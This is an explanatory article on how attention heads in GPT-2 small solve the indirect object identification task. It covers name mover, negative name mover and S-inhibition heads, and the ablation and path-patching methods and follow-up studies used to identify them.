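# Name mover, negative name mover and backup heads in GPT-2 small: how attention heads route a name to the output

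## The name-completion task and how a head's effect on the output is measured

GPT-2 small is the smallest of the GPT-2 language models that OpenAI released in 2019. It reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The network is a transformer with twelve layers, each containing twelve attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by working out what such components do. One of their most common worked examples is a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary".

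Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this completion back through the network and found 26 heads that are mostly responsible for it. They sorted the heads into classes, three of which act directly on the output. Name mover heads copy a name to the output, negative name mover heads lower that name's score, and backup name mover heads take over when an experimenter removes the name movers. Heads are named by layer and number, both counted from zero, so head 10.7 is attention head 7 in layer 10 (some papers write L10H7). Whether the three class labels fit depends a good deal on how one measures a head's effect, and different methods don't always give the same result.

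### The task

In the example, Mary is the indirect object (IO) and John is the subject (S). John appears twice, at S1 in the opening clause and S2 in the main clause. The prediction is made at the last position, END, which here is the final "to". A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates. They filled in first names from a list of 100, and places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Each of these words is one token long, so positions line up across sentences. Each template has versions with the first two names in either order, so a rule like "pick the name that came first" fails.

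A token's raw score is its logit. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates all the logits and divides by their sum, so the difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences, the mean logit difference (the logit of IO minus the logit of S) was 3.56, and IO scored above S in 99.3% of cases. A difference of 3.56 makes IO about 35 times as probable as S. The mean probability of IO was only 49% because the model also assigns probability to tokens that are neither name, such as "the" or "his", which can also continue a sentence like this one.

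Most work on the task reports the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain why in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Many components raise the logits of both names because a name fits next in the sentence, and the subtraction cancels this shared increase. Contributions to logits are also additive, unlike changes in probability. A component that adds 2 to a logit may move the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda also caution that the difference can grow because the IO logit rose or because the S logit fell, so one should also look at each logit separately.

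### How a head's output reaches the logits

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the description of the transformer that nearly all of this work relies on. Every token position has its own residual stream, a vector of several hundred numbers in a model of this size, which starts out as a representation of the token and its position. In each layer, the attention heads and then the MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time, read the current sum and add their outputs to it. A later component can therefore undo an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

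Heads are the only components that move information between positions. A head working at position *i* spreads an attention weight over that position and all earlier ones, with the weights summing to 1, and what it adds to the stream at *i* is

output at *i* = sum over *j* of (attention from *i* to *j*) × W_OV × (stream at *j*)

The attention weights come from another matrix, W_QK, which compares a query, computed by the head from the stream at *i*, with a key, computed from the stream at each *j*. Elhage and colleagues call the two halves of the head the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, which determines what it writes from there. Because the two circuits are separable, two heads can attend to the same name and write opposite outputs, and other heads can redirect a head's attention by changing its query without changing its OV circuit.

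A head "copies" when attending to a token raises that token's logit. Elhage and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to define copying as a property of a matrix. They settled on a summary based on eigenvalues, which roughly measures whether the OV circuit tends to raise the logits of the groups of tokens it reads. They warned that a matrix can score well on this measure and still lower the logits of some tokens it reads.

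At the end of the network the model turns the stream at END into logits. Each token has an unembedding direction, and its logit is the dot product of that direction with the final stream. Before that step comes the final LayerNorm, which subtracts the vector's mean and divides by a number σ that grows with the vector's size. If one folds the other details of the norm into the unembedding directions, a head's direct effect on the logit difference is

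direct effect = (head's output at END) · (direction of IO − direction of S) / σ

Because σ depends on the whole stream, each head's share of the logits depends partly on the other components. The usual remedy is to hold σ at its value from the ordinary run. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows, for a simplified version of the norm, that the logits are then an exact sum of the components' contributions. Wang and colleagues left the scaling out of their plots of head outputs. They report that the approximations they tried were complicated and gave similar results. The method is now called direct logit attribution, and researchers still use it in this approximate form. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also ignores the norm, and uses the sum over *j* above to split each head's contribution by the token it came from.

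A small example makes the arithmetic plain. All its numbers are invented. Give the stream three dimensions, let Mary's unembedding direction be (1, 0, 1) and John's (0, 1, 1), and let the final LayerNorm simply divide by 2. The third dimension stands for whatever the two directions share because both are names. Four imaginary heads write at END:

| Invented head | Output | Added to Mary's logit | Added to John's logit | Direct effect on the logit difference |
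|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1, 2) | +2.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| B | (−2, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| C | (0, −2, 0) | 0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| D | (0, 0, 4) | +2.0 | +2.0 | 0 |

For head A, the dot product with Mary's direction is 3 + 2 = 5 and with John's 1 + 2 = 3; halving both gives the entries in the table. Heads A and C get the same score although A promotes Mary and C only demotes John, which is the ambiguity Heimersheim and Nanda warn about. Head D strongly promotes names in general, but the logit difference does not reflect this at all.

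A head can also get a high score that doesn't depend on the prompt. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) studied a head in a four-layer model and picked four tokens, among them "bottom" and "Church", whose unembedding directions happened to align with the head's output. The head scored highly on prompts where the model's top prediction was one of those tokens, and its score stayed the same after the experimenters replaced its input with unrelated text.

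### Removing a head

The other way to find out what a head does is to ablate it, which means replacing its output with something else and seeing what changes.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant background, so removing it can disturb them for reasons unrelated to names. They also found the results noisy. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried to cut a model down to the parts that one task needs, and with zero ablation it had to keep more components to preserve performance. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses zero ablation for its main experiments, then repeats them with averages as a check.

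Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a set of reference sentences. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on one particular other sentence. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that both methods delete the information that varies across the reference sentences and keep whatever is constant. Suppose invented head A writes (3, 1, 2) when the answer is Mary and (1, 3, 2) when it is John. Its mean output is (2, 2, 2), which adds 2 to both logits. This keeps the information that a name comes next but removes the information about which name. Zero ablation would have removed both. Resampling has the advantage of using an output that the head really produces on some text, but a single substitute gives a noisy result, and McGrath and colleagues drew theirs from 15 alternative prompts. Among other variants, *Optimal ablation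 for interpretability* (2024) substitutes a constant tuned to reduce the model's performance as little as possible.

The reference sentences therefore decide what an ablation removes. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". These have the same grammar as ordinary IOI sentences, but no name repeats and no name is the right answer. A mean over ordinary IOI sentences would preserve the fact that one name occurs twice, which is half the solution. The researchers averaged within each template separately, so that a given position always has the same grammatical role.

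Other substitutions would reveal other components, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a sentence of the same type. Changing only S2 from John to Mary changes the correct answer to John, so comparing the two sentences finds components that track the indirect object's identity and position. It misses components that respond only to a name being repeated, because both sentences repeat a name. Replacing S2 with a third name removes the repetition, so those components show up. The three-name sentences change all of these features at once, which suits a search for all the heads involved.

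### Path patching

Removing a head in this way disturbs everything downstream of it. To find the heads that act on the logits themselves, Wang and colleagues devised path patching, which lets the change travel only along chosen routes. For the route from one head to the output it goes like this:

1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on its three-name counterpart, and store the output of every component in both runs.
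2. Run the IOI sentence again. Give the head under test its output from the three-name sentence, and hold every other head at the output it had on the IOI sentence.
3. Let the MLPs and layer norms recompute as usual.
4. Save the residual stream that arrives at the end of the network.
5. In a last run on the IOI sentence, put that saved stream in place of the original one, and compare the logit difference with its ordinary value.

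They averaged the result over more than 200 sentence pairs for each head. A fall in the logit difference means that the head was pushing the output toward IO, and a rise means that it was pushing against IO. The same method works for routes to other destinations. To see which heads influence a name mover's query, one saves that query in step 4, inserts it in step 5 and recomputes everything after it. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) later generalised the method to any set of paths through a network.

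Because the MLPs recompute in step 3, a change that passes from the head through a later MLP to the output still counts as direct. The dot product with the unembedding directions leaves that route out, so "direct effect" has two slightly different meanings in this literature. The difference seems to matter little in GPT-2. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared its unembedding results with patched direct effects on another task, and the two differed only in magnitude.

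### Why direct and total effects differ

A head's total effect is the change in the output when an experimenter ablates the head and lets everything after it respond. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes how to measure the direct and indirect effects separately. For the direct effect, the experimenter leaves the head unchanged until the very end of the model, then subtracts its output from the residual stream and adds the ablated one. For the indirect effect, the experimenter replaces the output at the head itself, so that later components receive the replacement, then swaps the original back in at the very end.

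McGrath and colleagues measured the direct and total effects of every layer in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact. For most layers and prompts, the direct effect was larger. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large, which is reasonable because removing a useful component, such as a head, eliminates its own contribution and probably also breaks some later component that needed it.

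Their toy model shows how that can happen. Let the output be *y* = *x* + *f*, where *x* is the contribution of an early component, equal to *u* in an ordinary run, and *f* is the response of a later component. If *f* always equals −*x*, the later component cancels the early one, and *y* is zero both before and after *x* is removed. If *f* is zero while *x* is present and becomes *u* when *x* is removed, *y* stays at *u*; this is self-repair. In both cases, the total effect is zero and the direct effect is *u*.

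The invented heads can illustrate both cases. In the erasure case, B sits in a later layer than A and writes against Mary only when A has written Mary into the stream. Removing A takes away both A's +1.0 and B's −1.0, so the logit difference doesn't change. In the self-repair case, B keeps writing as before, but a fifth head that previously wrote nothing starts to write (3, 1, 2) once A is gone. The logit difference doesn't change then either. An experimenter who looks only at the total effect would conclude that A is irrelevant, which is a fair description of the erasure case but a poor one of the self-repair case, where A was supplying the answer until it was removed.

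A head's total effect can also be much larger than its direct effect. The head may write little in the direction of either name and still be essential, because its output affects where a later head attends. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) found both patterns in Chinchilla on multiple-choice questions. The paper patched each of the 45 components with the highest direct effect (32 heads and 13 MLPs) and found that total effects followed direct effects "only somewhat". The two components with the highest direct effects had much smaller total effects, while one head in layer 24 had a very large total effect, nearly all of it through other heads.

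### The circuit

Wang and colleagues use "circuit" to mean the part of the network that accounts for a given behaviour. In rough outline, their circuit begins at S2, where duplicate token heads and induction heads detect that John has occurred before and at which position. The induction heads rely on previous token heads, which have written information about John at the position just after S1. S-inhibition heads move the result to END, where it directs the name movers' attention away from John. The name movers then attend to Mary and raise the logit for that name, while the negative name movers lower it.

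| Class | Heads | Attention on IOI sentences | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END to IO | Raise the logit of the name they attend to |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END to IO | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | From END; the target varies by head | Favour IO over S once the name movers are gone |
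| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END to S2 | Steer the name movers away from S |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 to S1 | Signal the repetition and its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 to the token after S1 | Signal the repetition and its position |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Token after S1 to S1 | Pass information about S one position on |

The top three rows list the heads that act on the output. Wang and colleagues call heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy" members of their classes because they also attend to other tokens. The circuit includes only attention heads, and the MLPs run as usual. Removing any single MLP after the first had little effect, but removing all of those after the first reduced the logit difference to −1.1, so the model favoured the wrong name.

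### The four parts of a role label

Calling a head a name mover involves four claims. The head attends from END to the indirect object. Its output at END raises the logit of the name it attends to. It selects the right name only while the S-inhibition heads are working. Finally, the first three claims hold over some range of text, which might be the 15 templates, any sentence with names in it, or English in general.

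Attention weights show where a head attends, and projecting its output onto unembedding directions is the natural test of what it writes. The condition under which it acts can be seen only by intervening on other components. The backup name movers are unusual because this condition defines them. Wang and colleagues identified them by their effect after the name movers were removed, and in the intact model they behave quite differently from one another.

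The range of inputs a claim covers is the easiest part of it to overstate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define a behaviour by the dataset on which one observes it, so that evidence for a narrow explanation isn't taken as evidence for a broad one. They add that locating a behaviour in certain parts of a network doesn't show what those parts compute. Heimersheim and Nanda also stress that patching results hold only for the prompts in the experiment. In the IOI circuit, for example, someone who knew only the general label "induction head" would guess these heads' attention pattern correctly but misjudge their function. Induction heads were named for their behaviour on repeated sequences, where they attend to whatever followed the current token last time and raise its logit. On IOI sentences they attend in the same way, but the S-inhibition heads use their output as a pointer to John's position.

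Errors are also easy to miss when a head is described only by a label. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, describes the IOI circuit from memory. The answer correctly lists head 10.7 as a negative name mover but also calls it a "subject suppressor", which is wrong because the head pushes down Mary more than any other name. When Wang and colleagues patched 10.7, the gap between Mary and John grew. If the head suppressed the subject, John, patching it would have shrunk the gap.

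## Name movers, the heads that copy a name to the output

A name mover attends from END to the name that should come next and raises that name's logit. In GPT-2 small, heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 do this on IOI sentences. They copy whichever name they attend to, whether or not it is the correct one. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 make them attend to Mary more than to John.

If a head copied perfectly, its direct effect on the logit difference would be roughly

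direct effect ≈ *c* × (attention to IO − attention to S1 − attention to S2)

where *c* is the amount by which a full unit of attention to a name raises that name's logit. This assumes that the head copies every name equally strongly and that copying one name leaves the other's logit alone, which can only be approximately true. The formula is useful anyway because it separates two claims that need different evidence. The constant *c* depends on the OV circuit, and it has to be positive for names in general. The attention depends on the QK circuit and on what earlier heads have written, and it has to favour IO.

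### Evidence that the heads copy

Wang and colleagues found the three heads by path patching from each head at END to the logits. Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply reduced the logit difference, but that alone doesn't show whether a head raises Mary's logit or lowers John's.

On IOI sentences, the three name movers give IO an average attention of 0.59 from END. For 500 samples, the researchers plotted a head's attention to each name (summed over S1 and S2 for the subject) against the dot product of the head's output with that name's unembedding direction. The correlation was above 0.81. When a name mover attended more to a name, its output pointed more toward that name, and this held for John as well as for Mary. A head that promoted the right answer regardless of where it attended wouldn't be expected to show this pattern.

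These measurements all come from IOI sentences, and they leave open whether the head would do the same with any name. For that, Wang and colleagues devised the copy score, which tests the head's OV weights directly:

1. Take the residual stream at a name's position, just after the first MLP.
2. Multiply it by the head's W_OV. The result is what the head would write if it put all its attention on that name.
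3. Apply the final layer norm and the unembedding to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Check whether the name itself is among the five tokens with the highest logits.

The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name ranks among the top five output tokens. All three name movers score above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a random ranking would put the name in the top five about once in 10,000 tries.

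The copy score ignores attention, so a head could score 100% without ever attending to a name in a real sentence. It also uses the residual stream near the bottom of the network, whereas a head in layer 9 reads a stream to which eight more layers have added their outputs. And a name counts as copied if it ranks in the top five, however small its logit is. But the attention measurements cover much of what the copy score misses, and together the two are good evidence that these heads copy names.

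Name movers may also copy tokens that aren't names. Wang and colleagues also ran the model on sequences of random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Most of the heads that act on the output in the IOI circuit also affected the logit of the token that came next in the repeat. This task doesn't require names, so "name mover" may be too narrow a label. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) uses the more general term "mover heads", and researchers have described such heads in GPT-2 medium and Pythia too.

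### How other heads control the attention

A head that copies any name it attends to is useful here only if it attends to the right one. The information needed to select that name has to enter through the query at END, where the whole sentence is available. The keys at the two names can't select it by themselves, because nothing at those positions can reflect that John occurs again later.

Wang and colleagues patched the paths from each earlier head to the name movers' queries, and heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out. When the researchers patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to S1 and less to IO, so the researchers named these four "S-inhibition heads". These heads attend from END to S2, with an average attention of 0.51, and copy information about the repeated name from there.

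A later experiment suggests that the S-inhibition heads matter more than the name movers in determining which name the model outputs. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, took pairs of IOI sentences and replaced the outputs of a set of heads in one sentence with their outputs from the other. If the model's answer then reliably follows the other sentence, that set is enough to carry the answer. They tested all 16,384 subsets of GPT-2 small's 14 most influential heads on 2,048 sentence pairs. The smallest set that worked consisted of three of the four S-inhibition heads. No single head or pair was enough, even when they searched all 144 heads in the model. So replacing the fewest heads needed to switch the name works by changing where the copying heads attend, without replacing the copying heads' own outputs.

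### The position signal and the token signal

The S-inhibition heads could steer attention away from John in two ways, which Wang and colleagues call the token signal and the position signal. With the token signal, their output contains the name, so the name movers avoid any occurrence of "John". With the position signal, it contains the place where the repeated name first occurred, so the name movers avoid that place whatever name is there. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) paraphrases both as "do not attend to this position / this token identity".

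On ordinary IOI sentences both signals point away from John, so one can't tell how much each contributes. To separate them, Wang and colleagues altered the sentences by replacing the names with random ones while keeping the pattern of repetition, swapping the first two names, or making the indirect object the repeated name. Combinations of these changes give six datasets, counting the original. In each case they ran the model on the original sentence, replaced the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads with their outputs from the altered sentence, and recomputed everything downstream.

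The table shows this for the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The formula in the last column is Wang and colleagues' approximation, 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token. Position is 1 if the position signal is original and −1 if it is inverted. Token is 1 or −1 in the same way, or 0 for a random name.

| Sentence supplying the S-inhibition outputs | Position | Token | Measured logit difference | Formula |
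|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John gave | 1 | 1 | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Alice and Bob … Bob gave | 1 | 0 | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John and Mary … Mary gave | 1 | −1 | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John and Mary … John gave | −1 | 1 | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Bob and Alice … Bob gave | −1 | 0 | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Mary and John … Mary gave | −1 | −1 | −3.16 | −3.30 |

The first row is the unaltered baseline. With a random name, the token term drops out and the formula gives 2.31, while the measured value is 2.45. With both signals inverted, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value is −3.16, so the output favors John almost as strongly as it favored Mary in the baseline.

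The table shows that the two effects add up. Inverting the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.54 when the token signal is original, by 4.41 when it is random and by 4.93 when it is inverted. These values are fairly similar, and half their average is 2.31. Inverting the token signal lowers the difference by 1.78 or 2.17, depending on the position signal, and half the average of those is 0.99. The position signal is therefore more than twice as strong. The third and fourth rows also support this, since the two signals disagree there and the logit difference takes the sign of the position signal both times.

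Wang and colleagues report that the formula's average error is 7% of the baseline. All six measured values are higher than predicted, by 0.28 on average. Adding a constant of 0.28 to the formula would reduce the average error to about 0.10. The model apparently has a slight bias toward IO that depends on neither signal, perhaps because some information about the right answer bypasses the S-inhibition heads.

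When both signals are inverted, the name movers attend to S1 and copy John. This is good evidence that the two classes have separate roles, because the copying continues as before with the wrong name. The logit differences in the table don't measure the effect of the name movers alone, because later heads of every class also contribute to the total and could respond to the altered signals. Wang and colleagues report that the two signals account for the whole average difference between the name movers' attention to IO and to S1.

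The position signal comes from the duplicate token heads and induction heads, which act at S2. Patching those heads with outputs from sentences with an altered position signal reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Using sentences that changed the repeated name but kept its position had less than 8% of that effect. The token signal must reach the S-inhibition heads some other way. They attend to S2, where the token is "John", so they can presumably read the name there directly.

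### What the position signal encodes

Wang and colleagues didn't know how the model represents the position, but they expected the representation to be mostly the distance between S1 and S2. To support this, they showed that a longer opening, which shifts both mentions of the subject by the same amount, left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 against 3.56). This result rules out absolute position but is compatible with several other possibilities, and they listed the question among the most interesting open ones.

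Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, concluded that the position signal is whether the repeated name came before or after the "and" in "Mary and John", so distance isn't needed either. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal activations as a sum of a few "features", directions that people can often interpret. Kissane and colleagues applied one to the attention output of layer 5, where several of the induction heads are. They deleted each feature in turn at S2, and only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2. All three responded to repeated words that had earlier stood next to "and", in some cases just before it and in others just after.

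They then tested this without the autoencoder, by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 with outputs from altered sentences. In one test they changed all the names and added filler text at the start and between S1 and S2. The filler changed the names' absolute positions and the distance between the two mentions of the subject, but the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where 0% is the result of zeroing these outputs. When they changed only the word "and" to "alongside", the model kept just 43%. With other substitutes it kept between 29% (for "including") and 68% (for "plus").

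The second result is a bit odd if the model tracks grammatical roles, because "Mary alongside John" still has a first name and a second name. It looks more like a shortcut tied to the very common word "and". All 15 of the original templates join the two names with that word, so the original dataset could not have revealed this.

The label "S-inhibition" is also slightly inaccurate. Kissane and colleagues traced one route from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to the query of name mover 9.9, and measured how it changes 9.9's attention to the second name in the sentence. The route lowers that attention when the second name is the subject, John, as the label implies, but raises it when the second name is the indirect object, Mary. In the latter case, head 8.6 is at least partly promoting the indirect object. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variation in the route's effect over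 100 prompts, so this description is a reasonable summary but leaves out a good deal.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, reached a compatible result from the weights. They used the singular value decomposition to split each head's OV matrix into 64 pieces, each of which reads one direction from the residual stream and writes one direction to it. They then measured how well the direction each piece writes matches what the QK matrix of head 9.9 reads. In head 8.6, the best match was five standard deviations above the average, and the other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant piece. Deleting the best-matching piece from a single S-inhibition head generally lowered 9.9's preference for IO over S1 by 7 to 14%, though deleting it from head 7.3 had little effect.

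Next, Merullo and colleagues replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of one of these directions. Scaling the direction one way made head 9.9 avoid the first name in the sentence, and scaling it the other way made the head avoid the second. The direction came from the weights, not from any sentence, so it contained no information about what the names were. The effect of scaling is roughly what one would expect if the signal records whether the repeated name came before or after "and".

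These directions carry most, but perhaps not all, of the signal. When Merullo and colleagues copied only the values along them from one sentence to a minimally different one, the logit difference fell by 97.5% on average, but the model switched to the other name in only 35% of cases. That fall leaves the two names nearly level, so it makes sense that fewer than half of the answers flipped.

### Sentences in which both names repeat

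Wang and colleagues proposed an algorithm that discards every repeated name and outputs the one left over. If the model followed it exactly, it would have no name to output when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this case by inserting a short sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", between the opening and the sentence in which John gives something.

The extra mention of Mary lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave S a higher logit than IO in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% normally. The control used the same passages with John in the middle sentence. The logit difference rose slightly to 3.64, and S had the higher logit in only 0.4% of cases, so the extra sentence by itself did not cause the drop. The S-inhibition heads attended to the second Mary as well as to the second John.

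So the circuit correctly predicts that the prompts are harder. But its algorithm would predict near-chance performance, and the model still gives Mary the higher probability in more than three quarters of cases. Wang and colleagues measured only the full model on these prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also ran the circuit on its own, using 200 prompts of each of two types. A "DoubleIO" prompt adds a remark such as "Mary was happy" after the opening clause, and a "TripleIO" prompt also adds a second sentence about her, such as "Mary sat on a bench."

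| Prompt type | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with restored paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

All figures are average logit differences. The full model does worse with each extra mention of Mary, although even on TripleIO prompts a difference of 1.227 makes Mary more than three times as probable as John. The wording seems to matter too, since Wang and colleagues got 1.23 with only one extra mention. Surprisingly, the next column shows that the original circuit's logit difference hardly falls, and on TripleIO prompts it is more than two and a half times the full model's. The circuit does best relative to the model on prompts that its algorithm shouldn't be able to solve.

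### S2 hacking

Nainani and colleagues traced this to running the circuit in isolation, and they call the mechanism "S2 hacking". To test a circuit, an experimenter replaces everything outside it with averages. This circuit includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at S2, because John is the only name that repeats in ordinary IOI sentences. On a DoubleIO prompt, Mary repeats too, and in the full model the same heads also detect this at her second mention. In the isolated circuit, averages replace that information, so the S-inhibition heads receive only the signal that John is repeated. They steer the name movers away from John, and the circuit gets the right answer because the experimenter's choice of positions already singled out John as the repeated name.

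In the full model, the attention of duplicate token head 3.0 supports the two names about equally, but in the isolated circuit it clearly favours John. The same shift appears in induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 and then reaches S-inhibition head 8.6. That head splits its attention roughly evenly between the second Mary and the second John in the full model, but in the circuit it attends to John more than twice as much as to Mary.

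Other S-inhibition heads don't depend on this. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, and 8.10 also favours it. This helps explain how GPT-2 small gets most of these prompts right without intervention.

To find out what the full model does, Nainani and colleagues restored some of the paths that the original circuit leaves out. For DoubleIO prompts, they added ten connections from the second Mary to the duplicate token and previous token heads, which lowered the circuit's logit difference to 1.621, about 77% of the full model's. For TripleIO prompts, they added twenty connections and got 0.974, about 79% of the full model's. The additions make the circuit worse at the task but more like the full model, in which the second mention of Mary does weaken the preference for her name.

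Nainani and colleagues repeated the path patching search on the new prompts and found the same name movers. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 again had the important direct effects, and no other head had a large enough effect to count as a new name mover. The same four S-inhibition heads had the largest effects on the name movers' queries. This search is better evidence than the paper's headline finding that the new circuits share all 26 heads with the old one. The researchers built the new circuits by adding connections to the old one, so some of that overlap was there from the start.

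What the name movers attend to changed more in the full model than in the isolated circuit. This is compatible with their role, which was to copy the attended name rather than find the right one. The copy score also carries over, because the OV weights are the same on every prompt.

The account of what steers them needed more revision. Each repetition seems to add some pressure against a name, with the result depending on the balance, so the rule can't be "remove every repeated name". If the position signal is a single setting that runs from "avoid the first name" to "avoid the second", as Merullo and colleagues' work suggests, two repeated names should push it in opposite directions and leave a weaker preference. This would fit the lower logit differences, but it's a guess.

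It is also unclear why the balance usually favours the right answer. Both the model and the extended DoubleIO circuit do better when the indirect object is the first name in the prompt. Nainani and colleagues suspect previous token head 2.2, which attends much more strongly to whichever name came first, whereas the other previous token head, 4.11, attends to both about equally. Their evidence for 2.2's role is mostly this attention pattern, and they left a fuller study of how the model chooses between the repeated names to later work.

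### Prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong

The duplicated names were meant to make the model fail. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) instead looked for failures on ordinary IOI prompts. They generated 300 prompts from four templates, 29 names, eight places and eight objects, and reported that GPT-2 small got 79.7% right. They describe this as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, which is puzzling at first because the original figure is 99.3%.

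The two percentages measure different things. Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever the logit of IO was higher than the logit of S, regardless of other tokens. Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model generate text, always taking the most probable token, and counted a success only if the first word was the indirect object's name. Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 40%, "Mary" 30% and "John" 1%. This would be a success under the first criterion but a failure under the second. Such cases should be fairly common, since the average probability of IO in the original study was only 49%.

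The prompts also differed, and most of the failures involved one object, "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about the keys (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). Across five random seeds for generating the prompts, the failure rate on the keys prompts stayed between 75% and 93.3%, so this wasn't a fluke of one sample. The model probably fails on these prompts because English speakers often say "the keys to the house" or "the keys to the car", which makes "the" a natural continuation of "John gave the keys to". The stricter scoring counts "the" as an error, just as it counts "John", even if the model greatly prefers Mary to John. The score therefore doesn't contradict the 99.3%, and it isn't evidence that the name movers failed on a fifth of the prompts.

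Moghadasi and Ghaderi focused mainly on the model's internal activations. They used a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features, trained on the residual stream at the start of layer 8, and looked for features that were more active on failed prompts. The strongest was automatically labeled "cryptographic keys". Its average activation was 10.3 on failures and 0.2 on successes, and it was almost inactive on every prompt that didn't mention keys. One appealing hypothesis is that the model confuses house keys with encryption keys and that this disrupts the circuit.

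They tested this explanation, and it didn't hold up. Removing the feature from the residual stream should have restored the right answers, but accuracy on the keys prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. The feature ranked first with only one of the five seeds. They also trained a simple classifier to predict failures, and it performed about as well on the raw activations as on the 100 best features (scores of 0.929 and 0.927, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The feature seems to record that the word "keys" is present, which is enough to predict failure in this dataset without causing it.

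The audit has little bearing on the name movers, because at the start of layer 8 all three of them and two of the four S-inhibition heads have not yet run. To tell whether the name movers caused a failure, one would have to check in layers 9 and 10 whether they attended to John, or whether they copied Mary as usual and some other word had a higher logit.

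## Negative name movers, the heads that lower the score of a predicted name

Like the name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend from END to Mary, but their output lowers Mary's logit. Wang and colleagues found them in the same path patching search as the name movers. They were the two heads that raised the logit difference by a large amount when patched. To test the OV weights, the researchers computed the copy score with the sign of W_OV reversed, so a name counts if it is among the five tokens the head lowers most. The two heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

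Either head alone noticeably weakens the model's preference for the right name. When Wang and colleagues ran their circuit in isolation without either head, the mean logit difference was 4.07. Adding back only 10.7 lowered it to 3.13, and adding back only 11.10 lowered it to 3.27. The drop of 0.94 from 10.7 divides the odds of Mary over John by about 2.6.

### The hedging guess

It is odd for a trained model to contain heads that lower the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model "hedge" and so avoid a very high loss when it makes a mistake.

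The loss here is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. It is large for confident mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives one name 99% and the other 1%. Its loss is 0.01 if the first name is correct and 4.61 if the second is. A more cautious model that gives them 90% and 10% has losses of 0.11 and 2.30. Caution raises the loss by about 0.10 when the favored name is correct and lowers it by about 2.30 when that name is wrong, so it lowers the average loss once the favored name is wrong more than about 4% of the time.

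In the IOI dataset, the next word is always the indirect object, so lowering its probability can only increase the loss. If these heads are useful, they must be useful on other text. The guess that they hedge also doesn't explain what triggers them, since a head that hedged equally against every prediction would make the model worse at predicting.

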